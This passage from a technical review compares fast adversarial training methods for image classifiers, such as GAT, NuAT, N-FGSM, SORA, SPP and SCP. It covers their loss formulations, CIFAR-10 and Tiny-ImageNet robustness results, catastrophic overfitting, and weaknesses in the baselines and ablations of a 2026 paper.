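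The noise and step sizes make the attack stronger even without the distance term. A pixel value changes by the full ε where the noise and the step have the same sign, and by ε/2 where their signs differ. R-FGSM, an older one-step method, follows the same noise with a step of only ε/2, so about half the pixel values return to their original values.

The training loss has the same form as the TRADES loss, with the squared distance in place of the KL divergence. This penalty matters especially for one-step training, because a single signed step finds the worst perturbation only if the loss is close to linear across the ball. If training makes the predictions change slowly around each image, the linear approximation becomes more accurate, which improves the next search.

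GAT uses CE instead of the margin so that the search and training loss can share the same terms. When Sriramanan and colleagues used the margin for both, the model reached only 23.22% clean accuracy and 10.98% under AutoAttack. They attribute this to the margin working poorly as a training loss. The experiment didn't test a one-step margin search with a CE training loss.

### One step compared with ten

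The main one-step baseline is FBF, named after the 2020 paper "Fast is better than free" by Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter. FBF starts at a random point in the ball and takes one signed step to raise CE. The table gives clean accuracy and then AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The radius is 8/255, except for the WideResNet TRADES model, where it is 0.031.

| Training method | Search steps | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-34-10 |
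|---|---|---|---|
| FBF | 1 | 82.83 / 43.12 | 82.05 / 43.14 |
| GAT | 1 | 80.49 / 47.30 | 85.17 / 50.27 |
| Plain PGD | 10 | 82.67 / 44.57 | not given |
| TRADES | 10 | 81.73 / 48.75 | 84.92 / 53.18 |
| TRADES with guided attacks | 10 | 81.32 / 49.62 | 83.58 / 53.32 |

On the ResNet-18, GAT's robust accuracy is 4.18 points higher than FBF's, and its clean accuracy is 2.34 points lower. Its robust accuracy is also 2.73 points higher than that of plain PGD training, and it takes much less computation. If GAT reuses the clean prediction, it needs three forward and two backward passes per batch, while ten-step PGD training needs 11 of each. On the larger network, GAT has higher clean and robust accuracy than FBF. FBF gains almost no robustness from the extra size, which Sriramanan and colleagues attribute to catastrophic overfitting.

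GAT doesn't outperform plain PGD training on every dataset. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, GAT reaches 67.98% clean and 28.92% AutoAttack accuracy, while plain PGD training reaches 68.62% and 32.98%. GAT is still well above FBF, which reaches 57.32% and 20.66%.

The choice of attack affects GAT's ranking. Against 500-step PGD on CE, the GAT ResNet-18 keeps 53.08% accuracy and TRADES 52.16%, so GAT seems to match TRADES, a ten-step method. Under AutoAttack, TRADES leads by 1.45 points. GAT's accuracy is 5.78 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with 3.41 for TRADES and 2.39 for plain PGD training. CE seems to be a poor search objective against the GAT model. Severe gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gap, because Square leaves the model with 53.62% accuracy, no lower than PGD does, and the gradient-based GAMA reduces accuracy nearly as much as AutoAttack.

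Sriramanan and colleagues combined guided attacks with TRADES by alternating between its usual ten-step KL search and a ten-step GAMA search with Frank–Wolfe steps and a constant λ. They kept the TRADES training loss. On the ResNet-18, this raised robust accuracy by 0.87 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.41. On the larger network, it raised robust accuracy by only 0.14 points, less than the typical difference between two identical training runs, and lowered clean accuracy by 1.34.

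They conclude that guided attacks help one-step training a lot and multi-step training only marginally. They argue that weak perturbations limit one-step methods, while the amount of training data now limits multi-step ones. The attack results suggest another reason for the small multi-step gain, since the distance term didn't strengthen ten-step attacks even on a fixed model. The 0.87 points may therefore come from the margin, the Frank–Wolfe steps or the alternation instead.

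### Separating the search from the training loss

GAT changes both the search and the training loss, but we can use its ablations to separate much of their effects. All five models below are ResNet-18s trained with one-step searches on CIFAR-10.

| Training loss | Search objective | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE on clean and altered images | CE | 89.24 | 33.16 |
| CE on clean and altered images | CE + distance | 90.21 | 32.29 |
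| CE on clean images + distance | CE | 80.05 | 44.21 |
| CE on clean images + distance | CE + distance | 80.22 | 46.52 |
| CE on clean images + distance | Alternating (full GAT) | 80.49 | 47.30 |

Changing only the training loss raises robust accuracy by 11.05 points, nearly four fifths of the difference between the first row and full GAT. It also lowers clean accuracy by 9.19 points, which accounts for all of the lost clean accuracy. Sriramanan and colleagues nevertheless write that this change alone doesn't significantly improve robustness.

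Changing only the search slightly lowers robust accuracy. But when the training loss includes the distance, the guided search raises it by 2.31 points and the alternation adds another 0.78, without lowering clean accuracy. Similarly, the KL search in the DeepMind grid did much less harm when the training loss also contained KL.

The benefit of the guided search may be smaller than it appears in the table. Sriramanan and colleagues retrained GAT six times and got accuracies of 51.70% to 52.35% under 100-step PGD, averaging 51.99%. The GAT model in the table scores 53.08%, higher than any of the six. The model with the same training loss and a plain CE search scores 51.80%, almost the same as the average rerun. If the reruns also scored about a point below the table's GAT model under AutoAttack, guidance and alternation together would add about two points on that test instead of three.

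### Measuring the change across a whole batch

GAT measures the change in each image's prediction separately. In 2021 the same research group proposed nuclear-norm adversarial training (NuAT), which measures the changes across a batch together. Let M be a matrix with one row per image and one column per class, in which each entry is the altered prediction minus the clean one. As Teymourian and colleagues describe it, NuAT uses

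CE(clean prediction, label) + λ · ‖M‖\*

where ‖M‖\* is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. Each nonzero singular value gives the strength of one independent pattern of change in the batch, such as probability moving from "cat" to "dog". Like GAT, NuAT uses its extra term in both the search and the training loss.

Squaring the singular values before adding them gives the sum of the squared distances of all the images, which is GAT's measure. The nuclear norm adds them without squaring, so it also depends on whether the images' predictions change in the same way. Suppose a batch has two images and four classes, and each image's prediction moves 0.3 of its probability from one class to another. If both move it from class 1 to class 2, the only nonzero singular value is 0.6, so the nuclear norm is also 0.6. If one moves it from class 1 to class 2 and the other from class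 3 to class 4, there are two singular values of 0.424, and the nuclear norm is 0.849. The sum of the squared distances is 0.36 in both cases.

A NuAT search therefore favours perturbations that change different images in different ways, and the training loss penalizes such varied changes more heavily. If M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and the columns of U and V give the patterns across images and classes, then the gradient of the summed squared distances with respect to M is 2UΣVᵀ, which pushes the strongest patterns hardest. The gradient of the nuclear norm is UVᵀ, which pushes every pattern equally, however small. NuAT thus loses the part of the momentum effect that made large changes grow faster than small ones. Each image's perturbation also now depends on the other images in its batch.

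Teymourian and colleagues report that NuAT needs four forward and two backward passes per batch and about three times the memory of plain one-step training. FBF needs two passes of each kind, and TRADES needs 12 forward and 11 backward. NuAT therefore keeps most of one-step training's reduction in computation.

In their tests with a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, NuAT reached 75.09% clean and 45.90% AutoAttack accuracy, making it the most robust of the 12 one-step methods. Ten-step PGD training was only slightly more robust, at 46.15%, but its clean accuracy was over four points higher, at 79.37%. FBF had 82.61% clean and 42.48% robust accuracy, so NuAT lost more than two points of clean accuracy relative to FBF for each point of robustness it gained.

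### Catastrophic overfitting at larger radii

All one-step methods risk catastrophic overfitting. Teymourian and colleagues examined a CIFAR-10 model that had failed in this way after training on plain FGSM. Its accuracy was 38.17% against FGSM with a step of 3/255 and 91.33% with a step of 5/255, so the larger perturbation did much less harm. Against multi-step PGD, its accuracy was below 1% at both radii.

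They call this epsilon overfitting. Every training perturbation has the same size, so the model can learn to lower the loss at that distance from the image while leaving a peak in the loss closer to the image. A multi-step attack can find the peak, but a single full-sized step misses it. A distance penalty doesn't prevent this, because it compares the predictions only at the two ends of the step.

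Stronger noise makes this kind of overfitting harder. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) propose N-FGSM in *Make Some Noise*. The method adds uniform noise between −2ε and 2ε to each pixel value, then takes a signed step of size ε. Unlike FBF, it doesn't clip the result to the ε-ball, so a pixel value can move by up to 3ε. Clipping after strong noise would remove part of the adversarial step and make the perturbation more like random noise.

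On average, the squared ℓ2 length of an N-FGSM perturbation is 7/3 times that of an FGSM perturbation and about three times that of an FBF one. But size alone doesn't prevent the collapse, since robust accuracy stayed at zero when de Jorge and colleagues enlarged the FGSM step without adding noise. With noise of size ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% robust accuracy, but the model collapsed with a step of 1.5ε.

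They also retested GAT and NuAT with a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, first with the original searches and then with N-FGSM noise. They attacked each model using 50-step PGD with ten restarts, at the training radius. The table gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy, in per cent.

| Training method | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 76.75 / 50.98 | 73.71 / 43.34 | 80.44 / 14.93 | 82.17 / 1.25 |
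| GAT with N-FGSM noise | 78.28 / 51.80 | 75.66 / 44.97 | 73.56 / 38.71 | 65.48 / 27.87 |
| NuAT | 73.22 / 50.10 | 71.08 / 34.35 | 74.38 / 17.54 | 80.10 / 3.29 |
| NuAT with N-FGSM noise | 74.61 / 51.12 | 70.37 / 44.62 | 65.56 / 38.24 | 52.79 / 29.19 |
| N-FGSM alone | 80.58 / 48.12 | 75.98 / 41.56 | 71.46 / 36.43 | 63.18 / 27.67 |
| Ten-step PGD | 80.71 / 51.33 | 76.13 / 45.02 | 71.24 / 39.93 | 62.11 / 32.22 |

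Robustness collapses at 12/255 for GAT and at 10/255 for NuAT. Clean accuracy rises as this happens, so it can't be used to detect the collapse. N-FGSM noise prevents the collapse in every case and slightly improves both methods at 8/255, where neither had collapsed.

Comparing the combined methods with N-FGSM alone shows the effect of the added term once training is stable. At 8/255, GAT's distance term raises robust accuracy by 3.68 points and lowers clean accuracy by 2.30. At 12/255, it raises robust accuracy by 2.28 points and clean accuracy by 2.10. At 16/255, it adds only 0.20 points of robust accuracy, which is less than the variation between runs, but still raises clean accuracy by 2.30. At 8/255 and 12/255, the nuclear norm adds slightly less robust accuracy than GAT's term and lowers clean accuracy by 5.97 and 5.90 points, respectively.

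With N-FGSM noise, GAT seems slightly more robust to PGD attacks at 8/255 than ten-step PGD training. This advantage may not hold under AutoAttack, because switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered the original GAT model's accuracy by over three points more than the PGD-trained model's.

### Other networks and datasets

In 2026, Teymourian and colleagues tested NuAT on several networks and datasets alongside their own one-step method, SORA, which has no disagreement term. SORA compares how steeply the loss rises at the start and end of the previous batch's step, estimates where the loss would stop rising, and reduces the maximum size of the next step if necessary. It then draws the step for each pixel value at random between zero and that maximum, so the model can't adapt to one fixed size.

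The table gives clean accuracy and then AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255, in per cent. PathMNIST is a set of medical images.

| Dataset | Network | NuAT | N-FGSM | SORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18 | 75.09 / 45.90 | 79.05 / 43.95 | 79.90 / 43.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 84.32 / 18.60 | 78.91 / 43.96 | 79.68 / 43.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28 | 86.53 / 7.13 | 82.54 / 45.26 | 83.44 / 44.96 |
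| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet-18 | 49.66 / 22.13 | 53.43 / 21.75 | 54.74 / 21.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28 | 20.99 / 2.54 | 57.28 / 23.74 | 58.58 / 23.77 |
| TinyImageNet | PreActResNet-18 | 34.80 / 10.32 | 44.66 / 15.77 | 45.30 / 15.38 |
| PathMNIST | PreActResNet-18 | 82.73 / 10.43 | 74.86 / 1.90 | 84.88 / 35.54 |

NuAT is the most robust of the three in two rows and fails in most of the others. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy is 45.90% with the PreActResNet-18 but 18.60% with the ResNet-18, although the two networks differ mainly in the order of operations inside each block. The ResNet-18 result has a standard deviation of 19.21 points, so NuAT evidently worked in some runs and collapsed in others.

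These collapses look more like the gradient masking in the unstable TRADES runs than like ordinary catastrophic overfitting. The WideResNet-28 trained with NuAT on CIFAR-10 keeps 29.37% accuracy under ten-step PGD but only 7.13% under AutoAttack.

The number of classes causes a separate problem. NuAT's usual λ of 4 works for about ten classes, but Teymourian and colleagues found that training collapsed on datasets with more, so they lowered λ to 1 for those datasets. This may be partly because a matrix with more columns can have more nonzero singular values. For the same total squared distance, the nuclear norm with K classes can be up to √K times its value when every image's prediction changes in the same way. That factor is about 3 for ten classes and 10 for a hundred, so the same λ could make the penalty much stronger relative to CE. Lowering λ prevented the collapse for the PreActResNet-18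 on CIFAR-100 but not for the WideResNet-28.

N-FGSM's noise doesn't always work either. On PathMNIST, N-FGSM keeps only 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack. Halving its step size gave 37.08% accuracy on PathMNIST under ten-step PGD, but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the same attack from 48.73% to 39.84%. SORA avoids collapse in every reported case with a single group of settings, which suggests that varying the step size matters more for stability than adding a disagreement term.

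Apart from the change to λ, Teymourian and colleagues ran NuAT with its published settings and didn't tune it for each network. They argue that a fast method loses its purpose if finding settings that work takes many training runs, since one could spend that computation on multi-step training instead. This is a reasonable test of convenience, but it can't show that NuAT would fail on a WideResNet-28 with better settings. They didn't retest GAT, so it isn't clear whether its per-image distance would be more stable. Pan and Yao (2026) proposed the FastAT Benchmark, a common framework for comparing fast methods fairly.

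## Cross-entropy plus KL divergence: the 2026 single point and structured confidence perturbations

Guided adversarial training adds a squared distance between predictions to cross-entropy. In November 2026, Wei and colleagues added the KL divergence instead, in a method they call single point perturbation (SPP). Its search maximizes CE + λ · KL, a kind of sum that the DeepMind grid didn't include. Their second method, structured confidence perturbation (SCP), leaves cross-entropy out of the search and takes one step in the direction that changes the prediction most. In their experiments, both methods had higher clean and robust accuracy than plain PGD training and TRADES. Most changes to the search raise one kind of accuracy and lower the other, so this result would be important if the new searches caused it.

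### How common are pseudo-attacks?

Both methods aim to avoid pseudo-attacks, perturbations that raise the loss without changing the predicted class. Wei and colleagues also use the term more loosely, for perturbations that raise the loss without truly changing the model's "confidence structure", the way it divides probability among the classes.

Wei and colleagues plot a ResNet-18's confidence on CIFAR-10 images as evidence that pseudo-attacks occur, where confidence is the probability of whichever class the model predicts. Many images altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack keep a confidence near 1, which they take as confirmation. But a model that assigns 99% probability to the wrong class also has a confidence near 1, and the Carlini–Wagner attack is designed to cause wrong predictions, so the plot doesn't show whether an attack failed or succeeded. Confidence drops sharply on the SCP images,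 but a prediction with a confidence of 0.4 may still be correct.

The paper's tables don't include a count of altered images whose loss rose while their class stayed the same, which would show how common pseudo-attacks are. The best indication is still the three-point difference that Robey and colleagues found between attacking with CE and searching for errors directly, which suggests that pseudo-attacks affect only a small share of images.

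### The SPP algorithm

SPP keeps the signed gradient steps of plain adversarial training but changes the objective they maximize. Let y be the true label, as a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Let p be the prediction on the clean image and p′ the prediction on the altered image. Each update is computed as follows.

1. Compute p on the clean image.
2. Compute p′ on the current altered image, and from it CE(y, p′) + λ · KL(p, p′).
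3. Compute the gradient of this sum with respect to the pixel values, and move each value by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Update the weights on a mixture of clean and altered images.

The stated limit is ε = 8/255, but the printed algorithm has no projection step to enforce it. The paper gives neither the step size nor the number of steps, so we can't work out how large the perturbations get. With the common choice of ten steps of 2/255, a pixel value could move by 20/255 without projection, two and a half times the limit. The actual implementation may still clip the perturbation.

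### The sum is cross-entropy with a softer label

Written out, the search objective is

CE(y, p′) + λ · KL(p, p′) = −Σ_k (y_k + λp_k) · log p′_k + λ · Σ_k p_k · log p_k.

The last sum depends only on the clean prediction, so it stays constant during the search. The weights y_k + λp_k add up to 1 + λ. Dividing by that total turns them into a soft label, a set of probabilities in place of a single correct class:

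s = (y + λp) / (1 + λ).

The objective is then

(1 + λ) · CE(s, p′) − λ · H(p),

where H(p) is the entropy of the clean prediction. SPP is therefore an ordinary cross-entropy search in which a weighted average of the true label and the model's own clean prediction replaces the label.

If the model is confident and right, p is close to y, so s is also close to y. The factor 1 + λ makes the gradient longer, but signed steps don't depend on its length. SPP then takes almost the same steps as plain PGD.

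We can see where the two searches differ by comparing how strongly each one pushes the score of each class. The gradient of CE with respect to the scores is p′ − y. Adding the KL term makes it

(p′ − y) + λ · (p′ − p).

The gradient with respect to the pixels is the sum of the gradients of the individual scores, weighted by these numbers. At the clean image, p′ equals p and the second part is zero, so an SPP search that starts there takes the same first step as PGD.

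The table compares the weights later in the search for three classes and λ = 1. We list the true class first and scale each set of weights so that this class has weight −1.

| Clean prediction | Current prediction | Weights, CE | Weights, CE + KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right: (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | (−1, 0.60, 0.40) | (−1, 0.60, 0.40) |
| Unsure: (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) | (0.30, 0.55, 0.15) | (−1, 0.79, 0.21) | (−1, 0.94, 0.06) |
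| Confident and wrong: (0.02, 0.97, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.50, 0.49) | (−1, 0.51, 0.49) | (−1, 0.03, 0.97) |

In the first row, the KL term makes no difference to two decimal places. In the second, it focuses the search on the wrong class that has gained probability. In the third, where the model was already wrong, the KL term makes the search replace one wrong answer with another.

This limits what SPP can do about pseudo-attacks. Suppose the first class is the true one and a search can reach two points, A with the prediction (0.38, 0.31, 0.31) and B with (0.40, 0.15, 0.45). Only B fools the classifier, but CE is 0.968 at A and 0.916 at B, so a search that maximizes CE returns A.

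| Clean prediction | KL at A | KL at B | CE + KL at A | CE + KL at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.030 | 0.092 | 0.997 | 1.009 |
| (0.95, 0.025, 0.025) | 0.745 | 0.705 | 1.712 | 1.621 |

When the clean prediction is uncertain, KL is higher at B, and the combined search selects B. When the clean prediction is confident, KL and cross-entropy are both higher at A, so no value of λ makes the search select B. The combined objective worked in our three-class example because the clean prediction was uncertain, with a probability of 0.576 for the true class.

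On misclassified images, a large λ can make a perturbation that corrects the prediction score higher than the clean image. Suppose the true class has probability a, the predicted class has a higher probability b, and a perturbation swaps them, correcting the prediction. CE falls by log(b/a), and KL rises from zero to (b − a) · log(b/a), so the correction scores higher than the clean image if λ is greater than 1/(b − a). This never happens at λ = 1, since b − a is always below 1, but at λ = 2 it happens whenever b is more than 0.5 above a. The highest-scoring point in the ball may still be a worse error, but it could also be the correction.

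### SCP takes one step along an eigenvector

SCP maximizes only the KL divergence. For a small perturbation η, this is about ½ηᵀFη, where F is the Fisher matrix, so the best direction is the leading eigenvector of F. Virtual adversarial training uses the same approximation of KL, but it approximates the eigenvector by power iteration, whereas SCP computes it from a much smaller matrix.

Let Q be a matrix whose columns are the gradients ∇log p_k, one for each of the K classes, and let Λ be the diagonal matrix of the probabilities p_k. Then F = QΛQᵀ. On CIFAR-10, Q has 3,072 rows and ten columns, so F is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix built from only ten vectors. Wei and colleagues form

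B = Λ^½ QᵀQ Λ^½,

which is 10 × 10. If v is an eigenvector of B with a nonzero eigenvalue, multiplying Bv by QΛ^½ gives

F(QΛ^½v) = QΛ^½(Bv) = eigenvalue · (QΛ^½v).

QΛ^½v is therefore an eigenvector of F with the same eigenvalue. SCP finds the leading eigenvector of B, multiplies it by QΛ^½, and moves the image once along the resulting vector.

According to the paper's complexity formulas, the direct method takes on the order of Kd² + d³ operations for d pixel values, and the smaller matrix takes dK² + K³. For CIFAR-10, that is about 29 billion operations versus 308,000. But the formulas leave out computing Q, which needs a separate backward pass through the network for each class. A "one-step" search therefore takes ten backward passes on CIFAR-10, as many as ten-step PGD, and 200 on Tiny-ImageNet. Power iteration would need far fewer, since Miyato and colleagues found that one round was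 enough.

Before SCP, Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018) had already moved an image one step along the leading eigenvector of F, in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*. Wei and colleagues don't cite this work, but *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026), which shares two authors with their paper, does. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, Zhao and colleagues found that the smallest perturbation that fooled the model had an average ℓ2 length of 1.06 along the eigenvector and 1.11 along the loss gradient. On ImageNet the lengths were 0.47 and 0.48. The eigenvector is therefore a slightly better direction than the gradient for a single step, at least on an undefended network.

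The small difference is understandable because, with two classes, the only direction in which F has a nonzero eigenvalue is that of the loss gradient. With more classes, F's top eigenvector and the loss gradient still point in similar directions if the model is confident and only one rival class has much of the remaining probability. They can diverge when several rivals are about equally likely.

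As in virtual adversarial training, the eigenvector doesn't determine which way to move along it, and moving the wrong way can lower the loss. Zhao and colleagues check the loss after the step and reverse the perturbation if the loss hasn't risen. SCP's printed algorithm has no such check, so the sign is whichever one the eigenvector routine returns. With the wrong sign, SCP would make the image easier to classify, and training on it would be more like training on clean data.

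SCP can produce a pseudo-attack even with the better sign. In the three-class example, a full step along the leading eigenvector raises cross-entropy from 0.551 to 0.685 without changing the predicted class.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Wei and colleagues compared SPP and SCP with plain PGD training, TRADES and six other search methods from research on attacks. Most of the six were designed to produce adversarial examples that also fool other models. NI-FGSM, for instance, computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current point, and PI-FGSM spreads each step over patches of the image. The table gives clean accuracy and then AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent.

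| Training method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 78.87 / 62.37 | 77.74 / 64.24 | 75.38 / 62.49 |
| TRADES | 80.72 / 64.93 | 82.47 / 67.31 | 80.20 / 64.69 |
| NI-FGSM | 81.28 / 65.08 | 82.63 / 67.39 | 81.33 / 67.13 |
| PI-FGSM | 82.61 / 64.22 | 82.51 / 67.00 | 80.40 / 67.79 |
| SPP | 81.90 / 70.15 | 82.49 / 70.66 | 83.12 / 70.99 |
| SCP | 82.69 / 70.47 | 83.17 / 71.50 | 83.24 / 72.50 |

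On the ResNet-18, SPP beats plain PGD training by 3.03 points in clean accuracy and 7.78 points in robust accuracy, while SCP beats it by 3.82 and 8.10 points. SCP beats TRADES by 1.97 points in clean accuracy and 5.54 in robust accuracy. SCP's advantage over PGD training is largest on the ResNet-50, at 7.86 clean and 10.01 robust points.

SCP and SPP differ by 0.32 points in robust accuracy on the ResNet-18. This is within the variation that the DeepMind study found between identical runs, and Wei and colleagues report no repeated runs. The gains over PGD training, however, are far too large to be chance.

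The paper also reports an attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors. This rate equals 1 minus robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, so it adds no information to those two figures and can make a less accurate model look more robust. On the ResNet-50, training with an attack called Jitter gives a success rate of 16.29%, which is lower and therefore better than the 19.34% for TRADES, although the Jitter model is about eight points less accurate on clean images and four points less accurate under AutoAttack.

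### The attack uses a smaller ball in a different norm

The AutoAttack figures above are for an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5, while training used signed steps with an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 8/255. Almost all the robust accuracies in earlier sections are for the ℓ∞ ball, so they can't be compared with the AutoAttack figures here.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74, about three and a half times the 0.5 that the ℓ2 test allows. A perturbation of length 0.5 changes each value by only about 2.3/255 if spread evenly, but it can also change a few values by much more than 8/255. Neither ball contains the other, but the ℓ2 test is usually easier for a model trained in ℓ∞. *RAMP* (2024), which concerns robustness in several norms at once, reports that a ResNet-18 trained in ℓ∞ has a clean accuracy of 83.7% and a robust accuracy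 of 48.1% in ℓ∞ and 59.8% in ℓ2.

Compared with that ResNet-18, SCP has about one point less clean accuracy and 10.7 points more ℓ2 accuracy, so its ℓ2 robustness is high for a model of this size trained with an ℓ∞ limit. But ℓ2 robustness can rise while ℓ∞ robustness falls. *RAMP* also lists the result of fine-tuning the same ResNet-18 for three epochs with SAT, an existing method for training against several norms. ℓ2 accuracy rose by 8.2 points to 68.0%, about as much as SPP gains over PGD training, while ℓ∞ accuracy fell by 4.6 points to 43.5%. Clean accuracy hardly changed, at 83.5%.

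SCP may gain robustness to ℓ2 attacks for a similar reason. The leading eigenvector is the best direction for a perturbation of limited ℓ2 length, so SCP's training examples may be closer in shape to ℓ2 attacks than examples from a signed search are. This wouldn't explain the results for SPP, which takes signed steps.

If the goal is ℓ2 robustness, the relevant comparison is with models trained for it. RobustBench lists 20 such models for CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5. SCP's robust accuracy of 70.47% would place it above four of them, but its clean accuracy of 82.69% is lower than that of all 20, which have at least 88.02%. A PreActResNet-18 by Leslie Rice and colleagues, trained with plain PGD in ℓ2 and stopped early, has 88.67% clean and 67.68% robust accuracy. SCP's robust accuracy is 2.79 points higher than this model's, and its clean accuracy is 5.98 points lower. Part of the loss in clean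 accuracy comes from training on larger ℓ∞ perturbations, and the ℓ2 test doesn't measure robustness to those.

Without an ℓ∞ test, it is also unclear whether SCP, as a one-step method, avoids catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a WideResNet-28-10 trained with plain FGSM at 8/255 had 84.89% clean accuracy and 0.00% under AutoAttack in ℓ∞. At 4/255, the same method gave 87.86% and 61.58%, so a test or training run at a small radius can miss the problem. SCP has probably not collapsed completely, because a collapsed model would be unlikely to keep 70% accuracy in the ℓ2 test. The collapsed FGSM model that Teymourian and colleagues examined had under 1% accuracy against multi-step attacks even at 3/255. But the ℓ2 test could miss a partial loss of ℓ∞ robustness.

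### A second attack gives a different ranking

Wei and colleagues also ran CW-10, a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10, it lowers accuracy much more than AutoAttack does, although AutoAttack is normally stronger.

| Training method, ResNet-18 | CW-10 (%) | AutoAttack, ℓ2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 46.20 | 62.37 |
| TRADES | 48.74 | 64.93 |
| SPP | 60.33 | 70.15 |
| SCP | 55.25 | 70.47 |

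CW-10 probably used a larger ball, perhaps the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, because the accuracies for PGD and TRADES are about what we would expect under a margin attack in that ball. If it did, SPP's 60.33% is surprisingly high. The best model of this size on RobustBench has 58.50% accuracy under AutoAttack in ℓ∞, and it was trained on synthetic images as well as CIFAR-10. But CW-10 is a weaker test than AutoAttack, so SPP's figure could reflect real robustness, gradient masking or both. Testing SPP with AutoAttack in ℓ∞ would help to distinguish them.

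The accuracy gap between CW-10 and AutoAttack also varies within a single dataset. On CIFAR-100, PGD-trained models are less accurate under CW-10 than under AutoAttack, by 7.37 points for a ResNet-18, 1.23 points for a ResNet-34 and 0.07 points for a ResNet-50. Depth alone is unlikely to explain such a large change, so the attack settings may have differed between the networks.

SCP passes one check for gradient masking, which is that adversarial examples transferred from other models should do less damage than direct attacks. Wei and colleagues made ℓ2 AutoAttack examples on three ResNet-18 models and tested them on a DenseNet-121, another convolutional network. The SCP-trained DenseNet-121 still correctly classified between 94.22% and 94.65% of the images it had originally got right, compared with about 85% under direct attack. The TRADES-trained DenseNet-121 kept about 93% on the transferred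 examples, so SCP's advantage there is only one to two points.

### Weak baselines make the gain in clean accuracy look larger

Part of the gain in clean accuracy comes from the low accuracy of the PGD baseline, which reaches 78.87%. Other studies in this report got 82.67% (Sriramanan and colleagues), 83.71% (Robey and colleagues) and 83.77% (Waseda and colleagues) from plain PGD training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. SPP, at 81.90%, is below all three, and SCP, at 82.69%, about equals the lowest. The TRADES baseline is closer to other published TRADES results, which range from 81.25% to 81.73%, and both new methods slightly exceed that range.

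On CIFAR-100 the baselines are much weaker. The PGD-trained ResNet-18 has 41.70% clean accuracy, versus 55.82% for Waseda and colleagues, and the TRADES model has 46.46%, versus their 54.74%. Clean accuracy for PGD training falls to 35.34% with a ResNet-50, although a larger network should improve it. This suggests that the larger models were undertrained or that their settings suited them poorly. A new method that learns faster under those settings would then show higher clean and robust accuracy without being better after full training.

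For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, Wei and colleagues emphasize SCP's attack success rate of 24.59%, compared with about 30% for two of the other methods. Jitter's rate is almost the same, at 24.84%, but its clean accuracy is only 32.45%.

GAWP, which perturbs the model's weights during training, is the most robust of SCP's newer rivals in a separate CIFAR-10 comparison, with 88.07% clean and 68.89% robust accuracy. SCP is 1.58 points more robust but 5.38 points less accurate on clean images, so it does not beat GAWP on both measures. GAWP's figures are close to those of the ℓ2-trained model by Leslie Rice and colleagues, and may also come from ℓ2 training. If they do, the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better under equal conditions.

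### Did the combined objective cause the gain?

Wei and colleagues present the PGD, TRADES and SPP results as an ablation, with PGD as "CE only", TRADES as "KL only" and SPP as the sum. But the comparison doesn't isolate the search objective, because TRADES also has a different training loss and SPP trains on a mixture of clean and altered images. In the DeepMind grid, the training loss accounted for most of the difference between PGD training and TRADES without extra data.

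Training on clean images usually raises clean accuracy by itself. In the ablations of guided adversarial training, the model trained with CE on both clean and altered images had high clean accuracy but low robust accuracy. Training on such a mixture could therefore explain SPP's clean accuracy, but it can't easily explain the whole result. A fair control would use the same mixture with a plain CE search.

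The experiment on λ also suggests that the KL term isn't the main cause. Wei and colleagues trained SPP models on a ResNet-18 with λ set to 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack changed only slightly, and they conclude that the method doesn't need careful tuning. This is unsurprising because, under the soft-label formula, λ hardly affects the search on confident images.

Setting λ = 0.1 is close to having no KL term. If the model gives the true class a probability of 0.6, the soft label gives it 0.964, compared with 1 for the ordinary label, so a search with λ = 0.1 should behave much like plain PGD. Yet the published PGD model scores almost eight points below SPP under AutoAttack. Either a tiny KL term has nearly the full effect, or most of the gain comes from another difference between the two models, such as the data mixture or the size of the perturbations. A run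 with λ = 0 and every other setting unchanged would distinguish between these explanations, but the sweep doesn't include one.

SCP's results also suggest that the combined objective isn't what made SPP more robust than TRADES. Like TRADES, SCP searches for disagreement without CE, but it takes a single step using a quadratic approximation of the KL, while TRADES normally takes ten steps on the true KL. If the combined objective explained SPP's advantage, SCP should be about as robust as TRADES. Instead, it is 5.54 points more robust than TRADES and about as robust as SPP. SPP and SCP may share some advantage in their training procedure that has little to do with how they search.

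The paper is less than a month old, and no independent replication has appeared.

### Tiny-ImageNet and vision transformers

SPP does better than SCP on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent.

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPP | 34.43 / 24.30 | 34.38 / 23.83 | 34.54 / 24.93 |
| SCP | 33.49 / 23.20 | 33.33 / 23.70 | 33.80 / 24.32 |

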